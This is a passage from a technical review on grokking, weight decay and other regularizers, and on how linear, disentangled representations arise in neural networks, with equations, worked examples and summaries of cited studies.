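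Momentum changes the time scale of grokking but not the mechanism. In gradient descent with momentum, a fraction μ of each step's movement carries over to the next. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solves a model trained this way exactly and finds that the unneeded part of the weights shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − μ) per step. In a simulation, the measured rate was 0.00208, which agrees with the exact solution, while the approximation gives 0.00200. Unneeded weights that affected predictions on new inputs shrank at the same rate as those that affected no predictions. The delay before grokking therefore depends on how fast weight decay removes the unneeded weights, whether or not any feature changes.

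### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking, even in a linear model. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained one linear model to imitate another on random inputs. When there are more training examples than input dimensions, the training data determine all the weights, and the model eventually generalizes without any penalty on the weights.

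The model learns some directions more slowly than others. Let ν be the variance of the training inputs along one direction. Gradient descent shrinks the squared error in that direction in proportion to e^(−4ηνt). This error is weighted by ν in the training loss but has full weight in the test loss, because new inputs vary equally in all directions. The model therefore learns slowly in directions where the training inputs vary little, and its remaining error there hardly affects the training loss.

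Late in training, the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². Levi and colleagues count an output as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold. The delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy is then approximately

ln[1/(1 − √r)] / [2η(1 − √r)²].

With η = 0.01, this gives:

| r | Test loss divided by training loss | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
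| 0.5 | 12 | 720 |
| 0.7 | 37 | 3,400 |
| 0.9 | 380 | 56,000 |

Both losses fall smoothly, including when the test loss passes the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in this model is an artifact of measuring accuracy, not a change from memorization to understanding. If r is above 1, some directions receive no gradient. The model then needs weight decay to generalize well, and the time it takes to do so is again inversely proportional to the strength of the decay.

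*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes linear classifiers that grok without regularization. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes, which make predictions from a kernel instead of trained layers.

A change in a neural network's features can cause the delay even without weight decay. Chou and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which networks grokked on modular addition without weight decay while their weight norm grew. Kumar and colleagues explain this as a transition from lazy to rich training. If we multiply a network's output by a large constant, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly change at first and the network finds a solution that suits its initial features. The loss is still not quite zero, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights and can eventually build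 better features.

The early kernel changes that Zheng and colleagues report and the early fall in critical dimension are evidence against a strict version of this explanation, in which the features stay fixed until test accuracy rises, but they are compatible with a version in which the features improve slowly from the beginning. In either version, a mechanism that requires the weight norm to fall cannot explain a network that groks while its norm grows.

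Many networks fail to grok without weight decay, which Prieto and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, attribute to rounding errors. The cross-entropy loss compares the exponentials of the logits. If the correct logit is 17 above a single alternative, the computer adds e^(−17) to 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic the result is exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the correct logit receives no further gradient. The network stops learning from such examples before it has found features that generalize. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the logits small, so it can enable grokking even if it doesn't favor one representation over another.

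### Changing weight decay or the representation during training

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) tested what controls when networks generalize after fitting their training data. At many points between fitting and generalization, they briefly raised or lowered weight decay and then restored its usual value. They followed 239,260 altered copies of the networks from 70 training runs on three tasks, including modular addition.

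In one run, the network had to decide whether two numbers were both odd or both even. It fitted the training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Changing weight decay before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on this delay. After that, even while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalize earlier, and larger decreases made it generalize later. The other tasks showed the same pattern.

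These results are good evidence that weight decay controls when such networks generalize. A falling total norm probably doesn't explain why weight decay's effect becomes consistent, because the norm stayed within about 4% of its initial plateau value in the main task. But Lin and Wang did not measure whether any variable became easier to decode.

Other experiments change the representation instead. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes networks trained with an added pressure toward the class structure of the task. In the main setting, where λ was 1, the representations of held-out examples from the same class became more similar to each other than to those of other examples, thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. The same amount of pressure toward a shuffled version of the structure produced almost no such similarity until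 late in training. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) also reports that directly altering the geometry of the representation changes the grokking delay, and that the representation's effective dimension falls near the transition to generalization. So in these networks the representation affects when generalization occurs, although the linear models show that it doesn't always do so.

A more direct test would be to freeze the hidden layers once a network has fitted its training data and keep training only the readout. If test accuracy still rose, the representation would already have been good enough. If it didn't, researchers could train the whole network at several values of λ and fit new probes throughout training, both for the label and for variables the network doesn't have to report. Chou and colleagues used such probes but did not vary λ on its own, while Sakamoto and Sato varied λ but measured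 the spread within classes. It is therefore unclear whether weight decay makes variables linearly readable during grokking or mainly determines when the network uses them correctly.

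## Do other regularizers have the same effect?

Other penalties can also cause grokking, and the delay depends on their strength much as it does with weight decay. But they favor different solutions. An L1 penalty sets some weights to exactly zero, a nuclear-norm penalty lowers the rank of weight matrices, and a penalty on activations can give each variable its own neurons if the activations cannot be negative.

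### How the penalties work

An L1 penalty adds β times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. Its gradient has the same size for every nonzero weight, so each step moves the weight toward zero by ηβ, where η is the learning rate. Weight decay's steps get smaller in proportion to the weight. If a weight of 0.5 receives no gradient from the rest of the loss, an L1 penalty with ηβ = 0.001 brings it to zero in 500 steps, whereas weight decay with ηλ = 0.001 only reduces it to 0.30. An explicit nuclear-norm penalty similarly subtracts about ηβ from each of a matrix's singular values per step, but weight decay has this effect only on products of matrices.

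Noise works less directly. Suppose we add independent noise ε of variance s² to each activation in h during training, and a linear readout W must output y. The average squared error is then

E‖y − W(h + ε)‖² = ‖y − Wh‖² + s²‖W‖².

The noise therefore acts as an L2 penalty on the readout weights. Training can reduce this penalty by making the activations larger and the readout weights smaller, unless the noise grows with the activations or another penalty limits their size.

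Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability q and divides the others by 1 − q, which keeps the average unchanged. For the same linear readout, this adds

[q/(1 − q)] Σᵢ hᵢ²‖wᵢ‖²

to the average squared error, where wᵢ contains the readout weights of unit i. Larger activations no longer help, because the penalty depends on their product with the weights. However, copying a variable into two units and halving the readout weights halves the penalty. Dropout thus favors redundant copies, while an L1 penalty favors few nonzero weights.

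An activity penalty adds the mean squared activation to the loss. The network could reduce this penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its readout weights, so researchers usually combine it with a penalty on the weights.

### Different penalties recover different structures

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) proves that the delay before generalization is proportional to 1/(ηβ) for a broad class of penalties. The result requires that gradient descent can fit the training data near the initial weights and that the solution favored by the penalty generalizes.

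In one of their tasks, a linear model had to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a weak L1 penalty, the model first fitted the measurements and found the correct coefficients much later. With an L2 penalty, the model cannot find them, because it converges to a combination of the 30 measurement vectors and misses the part of the true coefficient vector orthogonal to all of them. For random measurement directions, this part makes up 70% of the vector's squared length on average. The test error can still fall abruptly when weight decay removes large initial weights, but the solution is wrong.

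The second task was to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank two from 70 of its entries. A smaller example shows why the choice of penalty matters. Suppose a matrix has rows (2, 1) and (2, x), with x unknown. An L2 penalty on the entries is smallest at x = 0. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where it is √10, compared with √13 at x = 0. A nuclear-norm penalty therefore makes the two rows identical, which gives a matrix of rank one.

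| Task | L1 | Nuclear norm | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coefficients | succeeds | not applicable | fails |
| Low-rank matrix | fails unless the matrix is also very sparse | succeeds | fails |
| Addition modulo 97 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Notsawo and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on modular addition, using 40% of the pairs. The network generalized with all three penalties, but later when the penalty was weaker. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm of the weights grew even as the network generalized, as it did in the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay.

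L2 may do better in networks than in these linear models partly because networks multiply weights together. When the researchers wrote each coefficient in the sparse task as a product of more than two weights, a small L2 penalty with large initial weights did produce grokking. An L2 penalty on the factors favors sparse products, just as it favors low-rank products when the factors are matrices.

### Giving each variable its own neurons

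A variable can have its own direction even if many neurons share it. In the example of the colored object, position p and color c are each +1 or −1. Here are two ways to encode them in a pair of neurons whose activity cannot be negative:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Mean squared activity, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 + p | 1 + c | 4 |
| Mixed | √2 + (p + c)/√2 | √2 + (p − c)/√2 | 6 |

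Both pairs of neurons arrange the four images in a square of the same size. Their parallelism scores are 1, and a linear probe decodes both variables perfectly from either pair. But a mixed neuron needs a larger constant because both variables can lower its activity at the same time, so an activity penalty favors separate neurons.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove this for any number of independent variables eₖ with mean 0, variance σ² and range −a to a. Neuron j has activity zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ, and the neurons' total variance is fixed at C. The smallest constants that keep all activity non-negative give a summed mean squared activity of

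(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The second term is zero only if each neuron responds to at most one variable. A second theorem covers networks that receive mixtures of the variables, if the mixing keeps the variables' directions orthogonal and equally long and the readout's norm is fixed.

In simulations with six variables, neurons in a linear network specialized in single variables only when training combined all three of non-negativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty. In variational autoencoders (networks that compress images into a few noisy coordinates) trained on pictures of simple objects, stronger weight penalties also made single neurons more selective.

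An L1 penalty on activity did not separate independent variables. In the four-image example without the non-negativity constraint, the absolute activities of neurons equal to p and c add up to 2 for each image. For the mixed neurons (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2, the sum is 1.41, because only one of them is active for each image. L1 did separate mutually exclusive categories.

### An exception for rectified units

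The theorems assume that neurons respond linearly to the variables, but rectified linear units can respond nonlinearly. Whittington and colleagues later published a corrigendum with a counterexample in which rectified units that mix two variables need only half the activity of the best linear arrangement.

The same construction, applied to the four images, gives four units that each respond to one image. This is the memorizing layer from the earlier comparison, which has a parallelism score of 0. In both this layer and the square layer, which has units for "right", "left", "red" and "blue", the mean squared activities sum to 2 and the squared readout weights sum to 4. Penalizing activity and readout weights therefore does not favor either layer, even with non-negative activations.

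A penalty on the incoming weights can have the same effect. In the theorem by Wang and colleagues, the inputs are four orthogonal vectors. With such inputs, the squared incoming weights, including biases, sum to 4.8 for the square layer and 6.4 for the memorizing layer. So in this example it is weight decay on the first layer that makes the directions parallel.

### Missing combinations make neurons mix

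Variables do not have to be independent for neurons to separate them. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive the exact condition for a linear autoencoder with non-negative activity. Let s₁ and s₂ be two variables with their means subtracted and their signs chosen so that neither minimum is farther from zero than the maximum. The optimal neurons are separate if, for all nonzero weights w₁ and w₂,

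[min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)]² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)².

The first term is the squared constant that a mixed neuron needs, and the right-hand side contains the squared constants of two separate neurons. A mixed neuron can have a lower regularization penalty than two separate neurons if the variables never reach their extremes together.

For example, suppose 80% of red objects are on the right and 80% of blue ones are on the left. The condition still holds because all four combinations occur. But if blue objects never appear on the left and the other three combinations are equally common, the condition fails and some neurons respond to both variables.

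The condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty. In one simulation, removing a single data point changed the optimal neurons from separate to mixed. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. If the network is allowed small errors, very rare combinations no longer matter.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in a network of rectified linear units. Each image had one lit pixel, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the two variables were independent, the hidden neurons specialized, but only with the activity and weight penalties. Removing extreme combinations from the training data made the neurons mix the two variables. Correlations of similar strength that kept all the extreme combinations had much less effect.

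A neuron can also appear mixed because a researcher has overlooked a variable. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded the position of one object. Neurons that encoded the third object would seem to respond to both of the others if a researcher knew about only those two.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the condition to inputs in which the variables' directions overlap. The weight penalty then favors overlapping directions in the hidden layer too, which can make neurons mix variables they would otherwise separate, or the reverse. The extended condition does depend on the strength of the weight penalty.

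### Noise and weight decay in image classifiers

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) compared regularizers by looking at the features a network had learned. The network, a classifier for handwritten digits, used a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of its input. The score for each digit is then a sum of terms of the form Λ(v·x)², where x is the input and v is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the weights, with eigenvalue Λ. Each v can be displayed as an image.

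Without regularization, these images were grainy and had large values near the edges, where digits rarely have ink. The researchers then added noise to each layer's input, with a standard deviation one third of the input's own, so that the network could not reduce the noise's relative effect by making activations larger. This removed the large values at the edges and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay reduced the graininess but lowered accuracy. With both, the features were cleanest and accuracy was the same as without regularization.

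Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that adding noise to the input images made the features look more like digits and left fewer large eigenvalues. Dropout and noise added to the inner activations had no visible effect. Weight decay removed small eigenvalues but hardly changed the eigenvectors, which resembles its effect in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues. However, Pearce and colleagues judged the features by eye, and a cleaner image does not show that a latent variable is easier to decode.

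Regulating neurons' activity can also affect generalization. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, tested seven mechanisms on two grokking tasks. Homeostasis, which regulates how active each neuron is, improved generalization most, followed by removing connections. Directly reducing correlations between neurons had a smaller or less consistent effect.

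The main experiments by Notsawo, Whittington, Pearce and their colleagues do not establish whether L1, dropout or noise makes variables more linearly decodable, because none of them varied one of these regularizers at a fixed weight decay and measured the effect with probes or parallelism scores. Researchers could run this test on the modular-addition networks, which generalize under several penalties, by fitting the same probes to the networks trained with each penalty.

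### Rotating the axes

Once a network fits its training data, any of these weight penalties can move it among solutions with nearly the same loss. Unlike the L1 norm, the L2 norm does not depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate all hidden activations and rotate the readout weights to match, the network's output, the sum of squared activations and the sum of squared readout weights all stay the same. In a linear layer, so does the sum of squared incoming weights. An L1 penalty can change. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45° increases their L1 norm from 1 to about 1.41.

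Rotation does not affect the accuracy of a newly fitted probe or the parallelism score either. An L2 penalty can therefore favor a representation in which each variable has its own direction, but in a linear layer it cannot determine which neurons encode that direction.

Requiring activities to be non-negative removes this freedom. The neurons 1 + p and 1 + c place the four images at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) lie on the axes, so even a slight rotation would make some activity negative. If we added 1 to every activity, we could rotate the points by up to 18° in either direction, but the activity penalty discourages unnecessary constants. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington prove that if the neurons' activity patterns are different enough, the only rotations or reflections that keep all activities non-negative are those that reorder the neurons.

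A nonlinear activation function does not always single out neurons in this way. For example, the tanh networks of Wang and colleagues have mixed units.

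## Can gradient descent produce linear directions without weight decay?

Gradient descent can make a variable's directions nearly parallel even without a penalty on the weights that produce the representation. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, training on the prediction loss alone is enough to do this. In linear networks, how parallel the directions become depends on the inputs, the targets, the number of layers and the size of the initial weights. Small initial weights have some of the same effect that weight decay has in other networks, so training without weight decay can still favor a simple representation.

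### Large margins in next-token prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) models language with a set of binary concepts, such as royalty and gender. Each token corresponds to one setting of all the concepts. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". The network has a vector f for each context and a vector g for each token, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(f · g).

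Let Δ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in gender. "King" and "queen" give one Δ, and "man" and "woman" give another. Gender has a single direction if all these differences are parallel.

A context that fixes gender rules out half of the tokens. The softmax cannot produce a probability of exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the probability of the excluded tokens down. Let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors of two contexts that fix only gender, one to each value. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem as the loss

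Σ [exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)],

summed over all the differences Δ. To lower it, each Δ must have a large positive inner product with f₁ and a large negative one with f₀. Each Δ is therefore the weight vector of a classifier with two training examples, f₁ and f₀. On this kind of loss, gradient descent is known to approach the direction with the largest margin, which separates the examples most widely for a given length. Since every Δ has the same two examples, they all approach the same direction. The theorem states that if the context vectors stay fixed, the cosine similarity between any two Δ goes to 1. (The paper requires only that f₁ and f₀ differ, but if f₁ = 2f₀, no direction gives them opposite signs and the argument fails.)

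A small example shows how this happens. Let f₁ and f₀ be perpendicular and of length 1. Gradient descent then changes each Δ only within the plane of f₁ and f₀, and the part of Δ outside this plane keeps its initial value forever. Suppose two differences start with nothing in the plane and with perpendicular leftovers of length 1 outside it. After time t, their cosine similarity is

2 ln²(1 + t) / [2 ln²(1 + t) + 1],

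which is 0.49 at t = 1, 0.92 at t = 10 and 0.99 at t = 1,000. With leftovers ten times as long, it is still only 0.49 at t = 1,000. The differences become parallel because the useful part outgrows the leftover. Weight decay would shrink the leftover itself.

The fixed context vectors are a serious restriction. In a second theorem, gradient descent trains both sets of vectors, but all the Δ, f₁ and f₀ must start mutually orthogonal and equal in length. Both theorems cover only the part of the loss that concerns a single concept. The directions can also depend on which contexts training covers. In an illustration with three concepts, when training covers only contexts about the first two, the direction of the second concept depends on the value of the first.

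In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the average cosine similarity between token differences was 0.97 or higher. This may be partly because the vectors had only as many dimensions as there were concepts. With seven concepts, for example, 128 tokens had seven-dimensional vectors. In Llama 2, differences for the same concept were only partly aligned. Llama 2 is also a poor test of training without weight decay, because Kobayashi and colleagues found that its attention matrices were nearly balanced, which is a typical effect of weight decay.

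### Signal and noise in a linear network

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham solve the whole course of training for a linear network and two binary variables. Take position p and color c again, and write the mean input for each combination as

x₀ + p x_p + c x_c + (p × c) x_pc,

where the four vectors are orthogonal. Moving an object from left to right shifts this input by 2x_p + 2c x_pc. The first part of the shift is the same for red and blue objects, while the second changes sign with color. Yang, Saxe and Latham therefore call p the signal and the exclusive-or p × c the noise, although nothing about it is random. If the noise ratio ν is the squared length of x_pc divided by that of x_p, the parallelism score for position is

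(1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

For the bent square, ν is δ². The targets' own noise ratio is 0 if the network must output only position and color, and 0.04 if it must also output the exclusive-or at a fifth of the strength of position.

The network computes a hidden representation r = Wx and an output Vr. Its loss is half the squared error plus (τ/2)‖V‖², so there is a ridge penalty on the readout V but none on the hidden weights W. The solution assumes that V is always the best readout for the current representation. Signal and noise then develop independently. Let x, y and h be the strengths (summed squared lengths over the training set) of one of them in the inputs, the targets and the hidden layer. The hidden strength changes at the rate

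dh/dt = 2τxyh/(τ + h)².

While h is much smaller than τ, it grows exponentially at the rate 2xy/τ. Once h is much larger than τ, it grows like 2√(τxyt). Signal and noise both keep growing, but their ratio settles. If ν_x and ν_y are the noise ratios of inputs and targets, the hidden noise ratio approaches √(ν_xν_y), and the final parallelism score is

(1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)).

Suppose the inputs are the four orthogonal vectors, for which ν_x = 1 and the parallelism score is 0. With ν_y = 0.04, the hidden noise ratio approaches √0.04 = 0.2, and the hidden layer's parallelism score ends at 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. If the targets contain no exclusive-or, the hidden layer's score ends at 1, as it does at the global minima that Wang and colleagues found under an L2 penalty.

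Additional layers bring the representation closer to the geometry of the targets. With L hidden layers that all strengthen a component by the same factor, the noise ratio in the last one approaches

ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

With four hidden layers and the same inputs and targets, this is 0.04^0.8 = 0.076, which gives the last layer a score of 0.86. The first three layers end at 0.31, 0.57 and 0.75. Adding layers would bring the last layer's score closer to 0.92, the score of the targets. If the targets were noisier than the inputs, adding layers would lower the score instead.

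These differences affect how well a position probe fitted on red images works on blue ones. If the probe uses the difference between the two red class means and its outputs are roughly normally distributed, its error rate on blue images is about Φ(−αD/(2σ)). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the parallelism score, D is the distance between the blue class means and σ is the spread along the probe's direction. When D = 4σ, the error rate is 9% at a parallelism score of 0.67, 4% at 0.86 and 2% at 1.

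### Why small initial weights help

The final score doesn't depend on the initial weights, but the scores during training do. In the example with one hidden layer, position grows 25 times as fast as the exclusive-or while both are small. If both start very weak, position becomes strong before the exclusive-or has grown noticeably, and the score comes close to 1. The exclusive-or then slowly catches up.

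The table applies the exact solution to this example, with position and the exclusive-or starting at equal strength. One unit of time is how long a weak position signal takes to grow by a factor of e.

| Initial strength (h/τ) | Highest parallelism score | Time above 0.95 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 96 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 237 | 0.67 |

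In the last two rows, the score passes 0.95 after four or five units. Yang, Saxe and Latham prove that the time the score spends near 1 grows with the logarithm of 1/h. So for any fixed length of training, the directions look permanently parallel if the initial weights are small enough.

The assumption of an optimal readout affects the early part of this process most. In a simulation with both layers trained at the same rate, the early scores differed from those with an optimal readout, and the two runs became similar only later.

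### How much depends on the readout penalty?

Taken literally, the exact solution depends completely on the readout penalty. If we set τ to 0 in the equation for h, the hidden layer never changes, so the parallelism score in our example would stay at its initial value of 0. This happens because an optimal readout without a penalty fits the targets exactly from almost any features, which leaves no error to train them. With a penalty, stronger features allow a smaller readout, so the hidden layer keeps growing after the network has fitted its data.

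But real training does not start with an optimal readout. Consider ordinary gradient descent on both layers with no penalty at all. For one component, let w be the hidden weight and v the readout weight. The output matches the target when vw = √(y/x). As we saw for products of matrices, gradient descent without a penalty preserves the difference w² − v². If both weights start close to zero, w² and v² stay almost equal, so w² ends at √(y/x). The hidden strength is then

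h = w²x = √(xy).

The noise ratio is again √(ν_xν_y), and the score again ends at 0.67. The same calculation with more layers gives the same depth law. As before, position grows first, so the score is close to 1 for a while.

The formula for the final score therefore holds without any penalty if the initial weights are small. If the hidden weights start large, an unpenalized network can fit its targets mostly by changing the readout, which leaves the score near its initial value. The readout penalty removes this dependence, but slowly. When h is large compared with τ, h² grows at rate 4τxy, so the initial strength h₀ stops mattering only after a time of about h₀²/(4τxy), which doubles if the penalty is halved.

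### What rectified units change

Yang, Saxe and Latham also analyze nonlinear networks with one very wide hidden layer. With the error function, an S-shaped nonlinearity similar to tanh, the final scores resemble those of the linear network. With rectified linear units, the scores depend more on the inputs and less on the targets.

The difference is clearest when the targets contain no exclusive-or. A linear network then ends training with a parallelism score of 1, whatever the inputs. With rectified units, the score before the nonlinearity reaches 1 only if the inputs' noise ratio is at most 1. It ends at 0.47 for a ratio of 2 and about 0 for 3.5, and it approaches −1 as the ratio grows further. A score of −1 means that the direction from left to right reverses when the color changes. This may explain why tanh networks often have more parallel directions than rectified ones in practice.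 The noise-ratio limit of 1 also matches Wang and colleagues' condition on the inputs, which allows the bent square only up to δ = 1.

The nonlinearity reduces the score further. The paper proves that, for both types of unit, the nonlinearity never increases the score's absolute value.

### Tests in trained networks

Yang, Saxe and Latham tested the predictions about initialization and depth by training small ResNets on images of red and blue cubes and spheres with varying sizes, orientations and backgrounds. Networks with larger initial weights reached lower peak parallelism scores during training. The final score rose as depth increased from two residual blocks to eight, and rose from layer to layer within the deepest networks.

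The ResNets were trained with AdamW at λ = 0.00001 or less. At a learning rate of 0.001 and about 1,250 steps, weight decay shrinks the weights by at most about a thousandth of a percent, so it can't explain the trends.

The researchers tested the effect of the nonlinearity in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model. For each of 18 pairs of languages, they compared the representations of 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre". They then replaced the nonlinearity in the last feed-forward block with a linear function and reran the model without retraining it. The average cosine similarity between the word pairs' differences rose from 0.207 to 0.242, with an increase for every language pair. Probes fitted on half of the word pairs identified the language in the other half with an average accuracy of 95.3%, up from 94.4% before the change. Accuracy fell only for French and Spanish.

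These gains fit the theory, but they do not show how the directions arose or whether weight decay contributed. The original scores also show that a variable can be decodable even when its differences are far from parallel, since probes were 94% accurate while the differences had an average cosine similarity of only 0.21. The similarity may be low partly because each difference comes from a single word pair and includes whatever else distinguishes the two words.

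### Memorizing a graph

A representation can also develop a simple geometry when the task seems to require only memorization. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the edges of a graph. The network receives one node and must predict a neighbor. Each node is an arbitrary token, so its place in the graph is a latent variable.

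The network could give the nodes unrelated vectors and store the edges in a separate weight matrix, like a lookup table. Or it could arrange the nodes so that inner products between their vectors show which nodes are close in the graph. The researchers found the second arrangement in transformers, Mamba and simple feed-forward networks. In one task, up to 10,000 separate paths led away from a central node. Even when transformers learned only single edges, the two ends of a path had more similar vectors than nodes from different paths.

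Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The task requires knowledge of whole paths | The geometry appeared after training on single edges |
| Weight decay or dropout | It appeared in wide networks without either |
| Too few dimensions for a lookup table | It appeared with 512 dimensions for a cycle of 15 nodes |
| Gradient descent finds a lookup table too slowly | With frozen node vectors, a lookup table formed in 2 steps, while the geometry took about 100 |
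| A lookup table needs larger weights | In sparse graphs, its norm is at most twice as large |

The last test does not rule out an effect of weight decay, because even a small difference in norm can determine the choice between two solutions, as it did for the square layer and the memorizing layer. The networks' main training runs also used weight decay (λ = 0.01). In the small graphs, stronger weight decay or dropout made the geometry considerably clearer, although neither was necessary.

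The simplest network in the paper shows most clearly what remains without these pressures. It has one matrix of 100-dimensional node vectors, which it uses for both inputs and outputs, and it was trained with the cross-entropy loss and no regularization. When the graph was a cycle, the vectors ended up in two dimensions, arranged in a circle. The position around the cycle, written as a sine and a cosine, is therefore decodable and accounts for almost all of the variance.

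The two dimensions correspond to leading eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of neighbors. Powers of this matrix count walks of several steps, and the leading eigenvectors become more prominent in higher powers. These eigenvectors therefore describe the overall shape of the graph, even though the network was trained only on single edges. During training, the other components fade from the node vectors until the gradient is zero. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give only a partial explanation of this, without a full proof. Because the network cannot store an ordinary lookup table, studying it does not explain why deeper networks prefer the geometry.

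In deeper networks, the geometry is less regular, especially without weight decay. Along some directions, neighboring nodes are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close together. These directions help the network avoid predicting the input node itself, whose vector is most similar to its own. The overall shape may still be present, and a suitable probe can recover it, but it dominates the representation less clearly.

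Small initial weights may also have contributed here. By default, the small networks' node vectors started with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 1 under the usual PyTorch setting.

### Small initial weights or weight decay?

Small initial weights and weight decay both leave less of the initial random features in the representation. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, weight decay nearly eliminated the variance outside the two latent directions. If most of that variance came from the initial weights, starting with smaller ones should also reduce it. Repeating the run at λ = 0 with several initial weight scales would test this.

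The two differ when the targets themselves contain noise. In the linear network with one hidden layer, small initial weights without a penalty lead to a hidden strength of √(xy). With an L2 penalty of strength λ′ on both layers, the strength at the minimum is √(xy) − λ′, or zero if that is negative. If √(xy) is 1 for position and 0.2 for the exclusive-or, the results are:

| Training | Position | Exclusive-or | Parallelism score |
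|---|---|---|---|
| Small initial weights, no penalty | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| λ′ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| λ′ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Small initial weights only delay learning the exclusive-or, since gradient descent eventually learns everything the targets contain. A strong enough weight penalty removes the exclusive-or permanently and makes the directions perfectly parallel, but the network then fails to output the exclusive-or and outputs position at only 80% of its correct size.

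Weight decay can also correct a bad initialization during training, whereas small initial weights must be chosen beforehand and slow early learning. With one hidden layer, the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/h. With four hidden layers, the exact solution implies that reducing h by a factor of 10,000 makes the initial delay about 1,000 times longer.

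## How much do the data and the training task decide?

If a network is accurate on enough questions about its latent variables, they must be linearly decodable, with or without a penalty on the weights. The statistics of language can also give word vectors parallel directions without a penalty. Similarly, the final parallelism score in linear networks depends on the geometry of the inputs and targets. But the data and the task constrain only part of a representation, and weight decay can still affect the rest.

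### Locating a point from yes-or-no answers

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, consider a system that receives noisy observations of a point x* in a space of D latent variables. A fixed nonlinear map scrambles each observation without losing information. For each of N tasks, the system must give the probability that x* lies on the positive side of a boundary c·x* = b, which is a straight line if D = 2. The theorem assumes that these probabilities are the best the evidence allows. The argument then has five steps:

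1. Let μ be the mean of t unscrambled observations whose noise has standard deviation σ. This mean contains everything the observations reveal about x*, and its standard error is σ/√t.
2. The correct probability for a task is Φ(k√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k = c·μ − b is the signed distance from μ to the boundary.
3. Φ always increases, so each probability determines a distance: k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(probability).
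4. Distances to D boundaries with independent directions determine μ, much as distances to several cell towers determine the position of a phone.
5. The network computes each probability by applying a sigmoid function to a logit, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ, so k ≈ 0.589(σ/√t) × logit, and μ is approximately a linear function of the hidden layer.

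For example, if σ = 0.2 and t = 20, the standard error is 0.045. If the boundaries are the two axes and the correct probabilities are 84% and 16%, μ must be (0.045, −0.045).

Without the noise, every correct probability would be 0 or 1, so the outputs would contain no information about how far a point is from the boundary.

The last step is only approximate. The optimal logit is 3.8 at two standard errors from a boundary, where the linear formula gives 3.4, and 15.1 at five standard errors, where the formula gives 8.5. So although the optimal outputs determine μ exactly, a linear probe recovers it well only if most points are close to some boundaries or the errors from different tasks largely cancel.

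This proof does not use regularization, because it concerns only the outputs. It would even apply to a network with frozen random hidden weights, if its outputs were optimal. However, the theorem assumes that the boundaries are straight in the latent variables, so the tasks already depend on linear functions of them. Wang and colleagues make a stronger assumption, since their labels are the latent variables themselves.

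### Recurrent networks and transformers

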